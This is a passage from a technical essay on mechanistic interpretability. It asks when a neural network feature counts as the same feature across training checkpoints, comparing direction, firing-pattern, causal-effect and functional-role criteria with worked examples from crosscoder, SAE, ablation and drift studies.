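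If a feature has only rotated, a readout aligned with its new direction should restore the network's performance. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* tested this on an image classifier trained on five tasks in sequence. A new output layer, built from the current directions of the features that had mattered for each task, recovered accuracy on the first task but made little difference to the others. Most of the drop in accuracy seemed to come from features becoming weaker. The failure of an old readout therefore doesn't show that the feature has only rotated.

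The carriers behind the result in Pythia-160M are also unusual. An automatic labeler could not confidently interpret 19 of the 51, and many of those 19 were active on fragments of characters or on separators in web pages. Removing the 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (with a very wide interval, from 0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. The experiment therefore mostly tests features that handle the raw encoding of text, and is weak evidence about features for concepts such as plural nouns.

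### What a crosscoder takes for granted

Stecher and colleagues had to find out which latents kept their firing patterns, whereas a crosscoder gives each latent one firing pattern for all of training.

In the plural example, suppose the early feature has strength 4 on both "teachers" and "desks", and the late one has strength 4 on "teachers" and 0 on "desks". A single crosscoder latent can have only one value on "desks". If its direction vectors have length one at both checkpoints, the best value is 2, which leaves a squared error of 4 at each. Two latents can reconstruct both checkpoints perfectly. One is active on plural subjects, and its direction vector keeps its full length at both checkpoints. The other is active on the remaining plural nouns, and its direction vector shrinks to zero by the late checkpoint. A researcher who looks at this dictionary will conclude that one feature persisted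 and another disappeared, and will find no latent that became more selective.

Ge and colleagues use this behavior to argue that crosscoders align features correctly. Putting features with different firing patterns into one latent would add error, and spending two latents on one firing pattern would waste capacity. This is a good argument if a shared firing pattern makes two features the same. But it gives no independent support to that criterion, because the criterion is one of its premises.

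Their own crosscoder relaxes the assumption slightly. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there is large enough:

fⱼᵗ(x) = zⱼ(x) if zⱼ(x)‖dⱼᵗ‖ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Here zⱼ(x) is the shared activity, ‖dⱼᵗ‖ is the length of the direction vector at checkpoint t, and θⱼ is a learned threshold. Learning to Read Out uses the same rule and explains that, without the length in the condition, a latent would be active on an input at every checkpoint or at none. If the threshold is 0.4 and the shared activity is 4 on "teachers" and 0.5 on "desks", a latent whose vector has length 1 is active on both words. At length 0.5 the contributions are 2 and 0.25, so the latent is active only on "teachers". A latent can therefore lose its weakest inputs as its vector shortens and regain them as it lengthens. It can't exchange old inputs for new ones, because the inputs that activate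 it at a shorter length are always a subset of those that activate it at a longer one.

So when a crosscoder latent's direction turns between checkpoints, the researcher learns that the early activations contained one vector on certain inputs and the late activations contain another on the same inputs. This doesn't show that the early network had a feature of its own that was active on just those inputs, because the crosscoder computes the latent's activity from the summed evidence of all the checkpoints, and some may contribute much more than others. *fmxcoders* found this problem in crosscoders that span layers instead of checkpoints. The lengths of the direction vectors were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average determined when a latent was active. If late checkpoints dominated in the same way, the crosscoder would still fit an early direction, using whatever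 the early activations happened to have in common on the late feature's inputs.

Ge and colleagues partly answer this worry. For each latent in a small crosscoder, they trained a separate probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the latent was active. The probes made smaller errors where the latent's direction vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. So where the vector is long, the network's activations distinguish the latent's inputs from others. But the probes were trained to match the crosscoder's activity, so their success shows only that the information was available, not that the early network had a feature with the same firing pattern. Testing that requires looking for features at each checkpoint separately, as Stecher and colleagues did.

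### The choice of inputs

A researcher can only measure a firing pattern on a sample, and the result can depend heavily on what the sample contains. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a simple formula for latents that differ only in scope. If one latent is active on part of another's inputs, and equally strongly there, their similarity is

√p

where p is the share of the broader latent's squared activity that falls on the shared inputs. (This is for the version of the correlation that doesn't subtract the means, but the ordinary version is almost the same when both latents are rarely active.) Take one latent for all plural nouns and one for plural subjects. In a text where 81% of plural nouns are subjects, the similarity is 0.9. Where only 16% are, it is 0.4, and the pair fails the cut-off that Stecher and colleagues use. Neither latent has changed.

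The same thing happens with real SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories, and compared them on passages about animals and passages about family. Their method can divide a latent's activity among several counterparts in another dictionary, and in 91 of 120 tests the division differed significantly between the two topics. However, the overall mismatch between dictionaries differed by only 2.6% between topics, and in three larger models the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The choice of topic seems to affect a judgment about one latent more than an average over thousands. These SAEs differed in their random starting points, not their checkpoints, but comparing checkpoints uses the same kind of measurement.

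A defender can reply that this is only a limit on the evidence. On this view, two features are the same if they agree on all the inputs that the network might receive, and a larger and more varied sample gives a better estimate of whether they do. The reply is reasonable, and it suggests improvements such as including features for rare concepts. Stecher and colleagues leave these out of the comparison because they count a latent as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of their sample, or 100 tokens. But the reply leaves open which inputs the network might receive. Further training often prepares a network for a different kind of text, and two features that agree on the old kind may not agree on the new one.

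### Concepts that coincide on the sample

Two features can activate on exactly the same inputs in a sample and still represent different concepts. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes a latent in Pythia-1B that activates on "man", usually as the singular noun but also in "manned aircraft". In a sample without cases like "manned", a feature for men and a feature for the letters "man" would have identical activations. If the network replaced one with the other during training, the correlation between them would be 1, and the researcher would not see the change.

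The natural remedy is to write inputs that fit only one of the two concepts. If the features at both checkpoints are active on "manned aircraft", the shared mistake is good evidence that both respond to the letters "man", whereas a thousand ordinary uses of the word would fit either concept. An overall correlation gives such unusual cases almost no weight. If the sample contains 1,000 uses of the noun and 5 of "manned", a feature that stops responding to the 5 still has a similarity of 0.998 with the earlier version. The researcher therefore has to examine the unusual cases separately.

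This only works for alternatives that the researcher has thought of, and some pairs of concepts apply to exactly the same inputs. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so no drawing of a triangle could show whether a feature represents the equal sides or the equal angles. A defender of the view might say that such features detect the same thing, and that any remaining difference is in how the network uses them. That is plausible for triangles but less convincing for goals that coincide throughout training, where the difference could matter a great deal later.

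### Detectors that improve

The criterion can also indicate a change where there may have been none. Ge and colleagues found two latents in Pythia-160M, 50159 and 69636, that both mark the end of a phrase between a subject and its verb, such as "near the desk" in "The teachers near the desk are". Latent 69636 is more accurate. During training, the largest contributor to verb agreement shifts among these two latents and a third, which Ge and colleagues describe as the network replacing one component with another.

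But suppose the network had a single detector for the ends of these phrases and gradually corrected its mistakes. The inputs that activate it would change, and a crosscoder could represent that change only by letting one latent fade while another grew. The researcher would see much the same result as if one feature had truly replaced another. Intuitively, though, the improved detector still detects the same thing, just as a smoke alarm adjusted to ignore steam is still a smoke alarm.

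Matching separate SAEs is more tolerant, but it is most likely to fail when the detector has improved most. Suppose the late detector is active on exactly the 100 phrase endings in a sample. If the early detector was active on 60 of them and on 40 other tokens, the similarity is 0.6, and the match succeeds. If it was active on only 40 of them and on 60 other tokens, the similarity is 0.4, and the researcher records one feature disappearing and another appearing. More checkpoints in between would make each step small enough to match, but a chain of small steps could equally well lead to a detector for something else.

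Features that become more general raise the same difficulty. In Pythia-1B, *Crosscoding Through Time* finds a latent for the ending "-ists", as in "capitalists", that matters for verb agreement at earlier checkpoints. It also finds a latent for plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", that becomes important only later. The paper concludes that features tied to particular pieces of text are gradually replaced by more abstract ones. But the crosscoder would also have needed a second latent if the old detector had developed into the new one.

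A defender could accept the consequence that a detector activated by different inputs is a different feature. This is a sensible policy for explaining exactly what the network computes at each checkpoint, but not for deciding whether the network still represents the same thing, because it counts a feature as new both when training corrects the detector's mistakes and when the detector comes to represent something else.

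To separate the two, the researcher needs to know which of the early activations were mistakes. The firing pattern can't show this, because it includes the mistakes. For example, activating on "manned aircraft" is an error if the feature represents men but correct if it represents the letters. One possible standard is how the network uses the feature. If later layers use it to choose the form of a verb, then activating in the middle of a phrase makes the network choose wrongly, which is a reason to call that activation a mistake.

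## The view that a feature is defined by its causal effects

On the causal view, two features are the same if removing or altering them changes the network's output in the same way. Their directions and firing patterns matter only because they contribute to that effect. A researcher has to know what the network uses a feature for before calling an early activation a mistake, and finding that out requires an intervention.

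The main argument for this view is that a network can represent something without using it. In a thought experiment from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects gets an extra neuron, whose activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Yet the neuron has a direction and a reliable firing pattern, and a probe could detect the subject's gender from it perfectly. If further training connects the neuron to later layers, which use it to choose between "he" and "she", the feature is unchanged by the first two criteria but gains a function by the causal one. That change is probably what the researcher wanted to know about.

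### Information that the network doesn't use

Real networks also contain information that their answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether negated statements about geography were true, such as "Paris is not in Japan". In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, probes separated true from false statements perfectly, but the models' answers were much worse. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is 0 at chance, negative if a model tends to rank false statements above true ones, and at most 4.54 on this test. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus. The probes were perfect before and after fine-tuning, so a researcher who relied on them would have seen no change.

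However, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models represent truth as well as how they use it. A probe trained on statements without negation ranked negated statements the wrong way round in both base models, but the right way round after fine-tuning.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap during original training, in six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. A probe could detect the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within the range produced by random directions. In four early combinations, the answers became worse.

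Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. But the probe's direction may simply have been a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. In theory, the best probe is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group.

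Suppose a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so Δμ is (1, 0). Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best probe then points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the unrelated variation in the first. Adding this direction to the activations also changes the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

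Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from a probe to the mean difference Δμ in three chat models. They adjusted the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probe for truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference.

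Xun's result is therefore weaker evidence that the networks weren't using the variable. The result also matters for comparing checkpoints by direction. If training changed the correlation in the example from 0.8 to −0.8, the direction of the best probe would change to (1, 0.8). Its cosine with the old probe would be only 0.22, even though the concept would still shift the activations by exactly (1, 0).

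### Li's output test

Ablation doesn't require a separate choice of steering direction, because it removes only what the feature actually contributes. Li uses it to test whether matched latents have the same effect. The study trains five SAEs from different random starts on one layer of a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors, mostly one for each patch of the image. The test works as follows:

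1. Match the latents of two SAEs by direction, using the Hungarian algorithm.
2. Ablate a latent from the first SAE, run the later layers, and record the change δ in all the vectors that the encoder outputs.
3. Ablate its match from the second SAE on the same images, and record the change δ′.
4. Compute the error Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², where the sums run over the images. The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

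A match with no effect has an error of 1.

Li ran this test in three settings that differed in the encoder, the layer or the number of latents. Of the 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, 12%, 41% and 70% passed. The pass rate was 0% when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random, and also when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so a pair is very unlikely to pass by chance. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder vectors, which is close to the standard that Paulo and Belrose use, and 208 of them still failed.

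The reason is that small differences add up. Before the later layers run, the error depends only on what the two latents contribute at the edited layer. Li shows that this layer error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ is the cosine of the two firing patterns, and r is the overall strength of the second latent's activity divided by that of the first. The formula comes from expanding the squared distance between the contributions, using the fact that the directions have length one.

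If the latents are equally strong (r = 1) and both cosines are 0.9, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, and the pair fails. If both cosines are 0.95, the error is about 0.20, and the pair passes. If both are 0.7, the error is 1.02, slightly worse than for a match that contributes nothing. Two latents can therefore pass common thresholds for direction and firing pattern even though their contributions to the network are very different.

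The layer error wrongly predicted the result of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In the setting with the most later layers, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running those layers. But the prediction for one pair was still wrong on new images. That pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so the later layers made a small disagreement larger.

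Li's study compares SAEs trained with different seeds on one fixed vision model, not checkpoints, so both ablations pass through the same later layers. Because the model is the same, a failed pair shows that the SAEs differ. Between checkpoints, the later layers would differ too, so the layer error would be a less reliable shortcut.

The test also isn't symmetric, which is a problem for a definition of sameness. In the plural example, ablating the late latent has exactly half the effect of ablating the early one. The error is 0.25 when the early latent comes first, which passes, but 1 when the late latent comes first, which fails. If a feature can grow stronger during training and remain the same feature, a researcher should scale the two effects to equal size before comparing them.

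### Effects at three checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* does measure causal effects at different checkpoints. It uses sentences in which one verb form is correct, and computes

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

before and after ablating a crosscoder latent. The increase in m is the latent's indirect effect. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, m is −1.10. If ablation makes both 0.4, m rises to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.10. With 16,384 latents, separate ablations would take a long time. The paper estimates the effects with integrated gradients, which average how sensitive m is to a latent's activity at levels between zero and its actual value. It acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

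To compare checkpoints, the paper divides the absolute value of each effect by the total:

share at checkpoint t = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

It calls these shares the Relative Indirect Effect. In Pythia-1B, latent 3852, which is active on "man" and on "manned aircraft", has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Taken literally, the causal criterion implies that the feature was there at the first checkpoint, gone at the second and back at the third. But at the second checkpoint, other latents may have had its effect on verb agreement, or the network may have used it for something else.

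The shares alone don't show that the first and third effects were alike. Because the measure uses absolute values, effects of 0.52, 0.01 and −0.46 would give the same shares as effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. In the first case, the latent would have gone from supporting the correct verb to opposing it. Multiplying all three effects by ten would also leave the shares unchanged. A researcher applying the causal criterion therefore needs the signed effects.

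### When the later layers have changed

Comparing checkpoints is difficult mainly because training changes the later layers as well as the feature. In the plural example, ablating the early checkpoint's latent lowers the margin (the score for "are" minus the score for "is") by 3, while ablating the late checkpoint's latent lowers it by 1.5. Either the feature has weakened or the later layers now respond to it half as much.

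Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these two kinds of change by running the earlier layers of one model with the later layers of another. B is a base model and D is a version of it after further training. Y(U, L) is the score for the token that D prefers minus the score for the token that B prefers, when U supplies the earlier layers and L the later ones. Zhou computes

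C = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing B's later layers with D's when the later layers receive D's activations. The second is the effect of the same replacement when they receive B's activations. If C is close to zero, the replacement has about the same effect with either set of activations.

Across seven models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, C ranged from −0.54 to +2.20. In OpenMath2, which was trained on math, the new later layers raised the margin on math prompts by 3.43 when given the base model's activations and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. In most of the instruction-following models, the later layers depended much more on the model's own earlier layers.

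Training two models on the same targets doesn't guarantee the same dependence. Zhou trained pairs of models to give the same responses, but the prompts requested those responses in ordinary language for one model and with made-up codes for the other. Using codes raised C by 5.56 on one base model and by 4.18 on another, although models trained with either kind of prompt followed the requested format almost perfectly.

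Zhou replaces whole activation vectors, but a researcher could use the same design for a single feature by ablating it in all four combinations. The table shows how much the margin for "are" would drop under each of three possible explanations of the plural example.

| Earlier layers | Later layers | Only the later layers changed | Only the feature changed | Both changed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
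| Early checkpoint | Early checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Late checkpoint | Early checkpoint | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Late checkpoint | Late checkpoint | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows are the same in all three cases, so ablating each latent in its own network can't distinguish them.

The last column is the hardest to interpret. Each version of the feature works only with its own later layers, which would happen if its direction had rotated by 90 degrees and the later layers had rotated with it. Similarly, Stecher and colleagues found that restoring old directions in a final model did at least as much harm as removing the latents. A defender of the causal criterion would call the feature in the last column the same feature, because it still does the same thing in its own network. On that view, mixing checkpoints would give the wrong answer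 unless the researcher first aligned their activations. In Zhou's comparison of five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, such an alignment changed the average C only from 1.609 to 1.615, so a common rotation doesn't explain the dependence there. Such a rotation is more likely to matter between distant checkpoints of a model's original training.

Laubrock's work on negated statements shows how mixing two checkpoints can help locate a change. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations on the words of the statement into the base model at a single layer. In OLMo 2, copying at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23%, but copying the activations at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred 96% at layer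 10. The two models improved in much the same way, but a large part of the change in OLMo 2 was in how it represented the statement, while the change in Apertus was mostly in what it did with the statement afterwards.

Mixed networks can also behave in ways that neither original does. On a different task, telling AI-written summaries from human ones, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Replacing only the first layer of the base model with that of the fine-tuned model raised d′ to 0.73. The models were close to chance on this task, so small disturbances could have had large effects. Mixed networks are better evidence of whether the parts are compatible than of how either original normally works.

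### Comparing each checkpoint with the same algorithm

A researcher can avoid mixing networks by comparing each checkpoint with a simple algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. For verb agreement, the algorithm might find whether the subject is singular or plural and then choose the verb. In a test called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on "The key near the desk" and on "The keys near the desk", copies the candidate feature's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the feature represents the subject's number, the network should now prefer "are". A feature that passes at both checkpoints has the same effect in both, even if its direction and the way later layers respond to it differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on causal abstraction to define when two networks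 have equivalent interpretations.

However, the researcher has to find the feature first, usually by learning a map from the network's activations to new coordinates, one of which is the candidate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues question whether causal abstraction is enough for interpretability, because they found that with sufficiently flexible maps, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) transfers activity between two networks in both directions and uses the resulting behavior to measure how similarly they function. This method could handle rotated directions, but it also relies on learned maps, so it calls for the same caution.

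Sutter and colleagues show that even linear maps can mislead. In their thought experiment, the first coordinate is the unused gender neuron and the second controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Suppose the activation is (−1, −0.5) for "The man" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman". If the researcher chooses the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the candidate and copies its value from the "The woman" run into the "The man" run, the activation becomes (0, 0.5), and the network prefers "are". The subject's gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses it for this. The candidate combines a direction that detects gender with an unrelated one that changes the verb. They call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in trained language models on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

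Someone who fits a new map at each checkpoint could therefore find a feature with the required effect at both, even if neither network uses it. It might be safer to choose the candidate feature without looking at its effect on the output, for example with an SAE, and then test the feature on new sentences.

Failing the test is also only weak evidence that a feature is absent. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied the carry digits in long addition in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B. Probes detected the carries about equally well in both. But when Dalton swapped carry values between problems, with a learned choice of what to swap, the model gave the predicted answer for only one of 64 pairs of problems at the earlier checkpoint and eight at the later one. Dalton notes that the models may represent carries in a distributed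 or nonlinear way, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

### Redundancy and the size of an ablation

Ablation can also miss a feature's effect when another feature has the same effect. If two features are each enough to make the network choose "are", removing only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components first and then testing which others have become important. It concludes that a component's causal importance depends on which other components are still available.

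Latent 3852's share may be near zero after 4 billion tokens because the network had acquired a second detector that made the first one unnecessary. The network might later have lost the second detector. A researcher could check this by ablating latent 3852 together with the latents whose effects grew at that checkpoint.

Sometimes the compensation comes from components that were already opposing the feature before the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four chat models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components counteracted these neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removed this opposition, so the ablation had a smaller effect than the neurons' own contribution.

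Suppose a feature adds 10 to the score for the correct answer, and later components respond by subtracting 4. Ablating the feature then lowers the score by 6. If further training makes the later components subtract 7 instead, the ablation effect falls to 3, although the feature still adds 10.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that different ways of ablating a feature amount to different doses of the same intervention. On their scale, a feature's normal value is 1 on a true statement and −1 on the matching false statement. Suppose a feature has activity 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, well beyond the value for the false statement. If training lowers the two activities to 4 and 0, they still differ by 4, but setting the feature to zero is now a dose of only −1. If the effect of ablation is proportional to the change in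 activity, it falls by a third. A researcher would conclude that the feature had weakened, although it distinguishes true from false statements as strongly as before. Setting the activity halfway between its two values at each checkpoint would make the comparison fairer.

### The choice of output

Two features can have the same effect on one output and different effects on another. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares one correct verb with one wrong one, so it would miss a change in how a latent affects other words. Under Dalton's much stricter standard, an intervention on a carry succeeds only if the expected digit of the answer changes and all the others stay the same.

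The choice of outputs made little difference in Li's study. When Li compared all the output vectors, 12 to 70% of pairs passed, and when Li compared only the vector that represents the whole image, 13 to 69% passed. But the two kinds of output come from the same encoder and are closely related. A language feature's effects on the word "are" and on an unrelated word could differ much more.

A language model's vocabulary stays the same throughout training, so a researcher can compare a feature's effect on the score for "are" between checkpoints without aligning anything. The output of a vision encoder is itself an internal representation and could rotate during training, so a researcher would have to align the outputs of two checkpoints before using Li's test on them.

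Even a comparison of effects on every word in the vocabulary covers only the sampled inputs. Two plural features might have identical effects in short sentences, where the subject is next to the verb, and different effects in long ones. The network might still produce the right verb in the long sentences by using another feature. Ablating the first feature would show that its effect there had changed, but not that another feature had replaced it.

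## The view that a feature is defined by its role in behavior

If one feature takes over from another and the network still chooses the right verb, then on the role view they are the same feature, because the second does the job that the first did. A researcher who compared only the two features' separate effects would miss what persisted.

People often identify things by what they do. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) points out that tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers. Similarly, a wooden piece and a plastic one can both be pawns. Training gives another reason to identify a network's features this way. It adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, so if several arrangements of units do the same job and give equally good outputs, the loss doesn't keep the network in any one of them. But the loss does rise if the job isn't done. So if the network keeps doing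 a job while the parts that do it change, the job seems to be what persists.

The causal criterion compares the effects of removing one component at each checkpoint. A feature's role also includes the situations that trigger it, the other states it works with, and the results in each situation. A plural-subject feature should become active on "The teachers near the desk" and also on "The teacher and the student". It should combine with the tense to produce "are" or "were", and later in the text it should favor "they" over "she". Suppose unit A does all of this at an early checkpoint, while at a late one unit B does it in short sentences and unit C in long ones. The role criterion treats B and C together as the same feature A carried, whereas the causal criterion treats them as new features because neither has A's effect. A researcher would still need interventions to test whether the role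 is the same, but on B and C jointly.

### A code model whose neurons keep changing

The best evidence that a network can keep performing a function while the parts that perform it change comes from OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", across 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens of training. The units in this study are the 147,456 neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately.

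To find the neurons that respond to a construct, Wilam ran the model on 720 generated prompts that contain it and 720 that contain the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. For each neuron, Wilam subtracted the average activity on the second set from the average on the first, then divided the difference by that neuron's ordinary spread. The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest results. Repeating this with new prompts at the same checkpoint gives a set of carriers that overlaps with the first by about 84%, so the noise floor for turnover is about 16%. Two random sets of neurons of this size would overlap by 5%.

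For 16 of the constructs, Wilam could also measure behavior, because Python's grammar restricts what can come next. For example, a colon has to follow "for x in y". The model's loss at such positions stopped improving within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After that, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four.

Wilam then set the carriers' activity to zero and compared the rise in loss with the rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. The table gives the median difference across the constructs.

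| Tokens of training | Neurons removed | Extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | Current carriers | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | Current carriers | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | Current carriers | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | Carriers from 84 billion | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 10 of 14 |

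An extra loss of 0.40 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. Wilam concludes that the model relied more and more on its current carriers even while the behavior stayed the same. The growth after 84 billion tokens is less certain than the earlier growth, because the later two intervals nearly coincide. The number of constructs for which removing the carriers did more harm than removing any of 320 random sets also rose from two of 16 at the start to eight, then stayed at eight.

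The set of carrier neurons never settled. Just after 84 billion tokens, 40% of a typical set changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, beyond the change attributable to noise. Near the end of training, the figure was still 30%. To check that the method could detect settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured series. The method found at least 99% of abrupt cases up to 1.5 trillion tokens and at least 99% of gradual cases up to 500 billion. It found no gradual cases at 1 trillion or later, so the set could still have been settling slowly late in training.

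The last row of the table matters most for the role view. By the end, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers, and removing the old set had an effect indistinguishable from that of removing a random set. That alone doesn't show the old neurons had lost their function, because the interval also includes 0.40. But when Wilam compared the two sets directly, removing the old one did 0.28 nats less harm than removing the current one (interval 0.11 to 0.77). Much of the function had evidently moved to other neurons.

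The neurons that took over had often carried the construct before. Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% later returned to it, compared with 17% of other neurons outside the set at the same time. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct and says the model uses a changing subset of them. Among five possible causes, Wilam finds the best support for the idea that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and that training moves the model among them. Random noise in training doesn't seem to be enough to explain the changes. A published derivation for a two-layer network predicts that noise moves the representations of frequent inputs more slowly, but the sets of neurons carrying frequent constructs changed about as fast as those carrying rare ones.

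Wilam takes the term "representational drift" from neuroscience, where it means that the neurons carrying a representation change over days and weeks while the animal's behavior stays stable and the information can still be read from the changing population. Wilam's citations include studies of the parietal cortex by Driscoll and colleagues (2017) and the olfactory cortex by Schoonover and colleagues (2021). If the parallel is right, brains and artificial networks can both keep a function without keeping the units that first carried it.

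### How much of the role stayed the same

Wilam's measure of behavior covers only a small part of what a construct does. A "for" loop also gives x a meaning in later lines, and predicting those later uses of x is harder than predicting a colon. The loss on those predictions fell from about 6 nats to 2.5, which Wilam considers well above the best possible value. The study therefore shows that one result of the role was stable in one kind of situation. It doesn't test whether the same situations triggered the carriers throughout training, or whether the carriers worked with other parts of the network in the same way.

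Ablating the carriers of the "for" loop may do more harm than ablating random sets partly because it disrupts the model more generally. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, reports that these carriers are concentrated among neurons that carry many other constructs, and random sets contain fewer of these shared neurons.

The amount of drift may also depend on which units a researcher selects. Wilam cites a study by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) of subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. Accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention heads involved, which move information between tokens, kept changing after that in every training run. The number of neurons that mattered most fell from 555 to a few dozen, and these largely persisted. A small group of neurons chosen for their effect on the output may be more stable than 7,373 chosen for their response to the input.

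Drift also slowed for all 169 constructs on a branch of OpenCoder's training in which the learning rate fell. The training data changed at the same time, so Wilam can't say which change caused the slowdown.

### What changing neurons leave open about directions

A feature can move to different neurons and keep the same direction in the activations that pass between layers. Each neuron adds its own vector to those activations, in proportion to its activity. Suppose two neurons with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have activities 3 and 4, and together add (3, 4). If a third neuron with the vector (0.6, 0.8) replaces them at activity 5, it also adds (3, 4), so the later layers receive exactly the same signal. A defender of the direction criterion could accept everything Wilam found and still say that the feature kept its direction.

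Wilam's measurements don't decide this, because Wilam didn't track the constructs' directions in the activations between layers. The list of differences for all 147,456 neurons is also a direction, in a space with one axis for each neuron, and that direction kept turning. Beyond what noise would explain, its cosine similarity between checkpoints 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart fell by 0.49 soon after 84 billion tokens and by 0.24 near the end of training.

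Wilam did fit linear probes to those activations, and their median accuracy was 0.998 to 0.999 at each of three trained checkpoints, compared with 0.653 in an untrained model. Each checkpoint had its own probe, so the scores show that the construct stayed readable but not whether its direction stayed the same. Applying the probe from 84 billion tokens, unchanged, to the final model would test this directly. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders on Pythia-160M and found that directions turned throughout training, so OpenCoder's may well have turned too.

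### Functional-role semantics

The role criterion resembles a theory of meaning that philosophers call conceptual or functional role semantics. As *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) summarizes it, a representation's meaning depends on its role in how an agent perceives, thinks and decides, including the role it would play in circumstances that never arise.

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) gives the example of an arrow in the brain's internal language. Suppose the brain contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If it then adds "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal". If it adds "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". If it needs to find out whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for "Felix is a cat". The arrow means "if … then" because it takes part in these transitions, and a symbol of any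 other shape that took part in them would mean the same.

A conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter for inference, decision making and the like. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining or results from it, but not the amusement that herring may give to penguins.

For Block, a representation's role includes nothing outside the body, and a second factor determines what the representation refers to. Representations in two systems could therefore have the same role but refer to different things. Harman's *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* instead counts relations to things in the world as part of the role.

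### If every connection counts

Block thinks the crucial question for the theory is when two roles are the same. One person might infer "dangerous" from "tiger" while another wouldn't. If every inference counts toward a word's role, "tiger" has a different role for each of them, and the difference spreads to all the words they connect with tigers.

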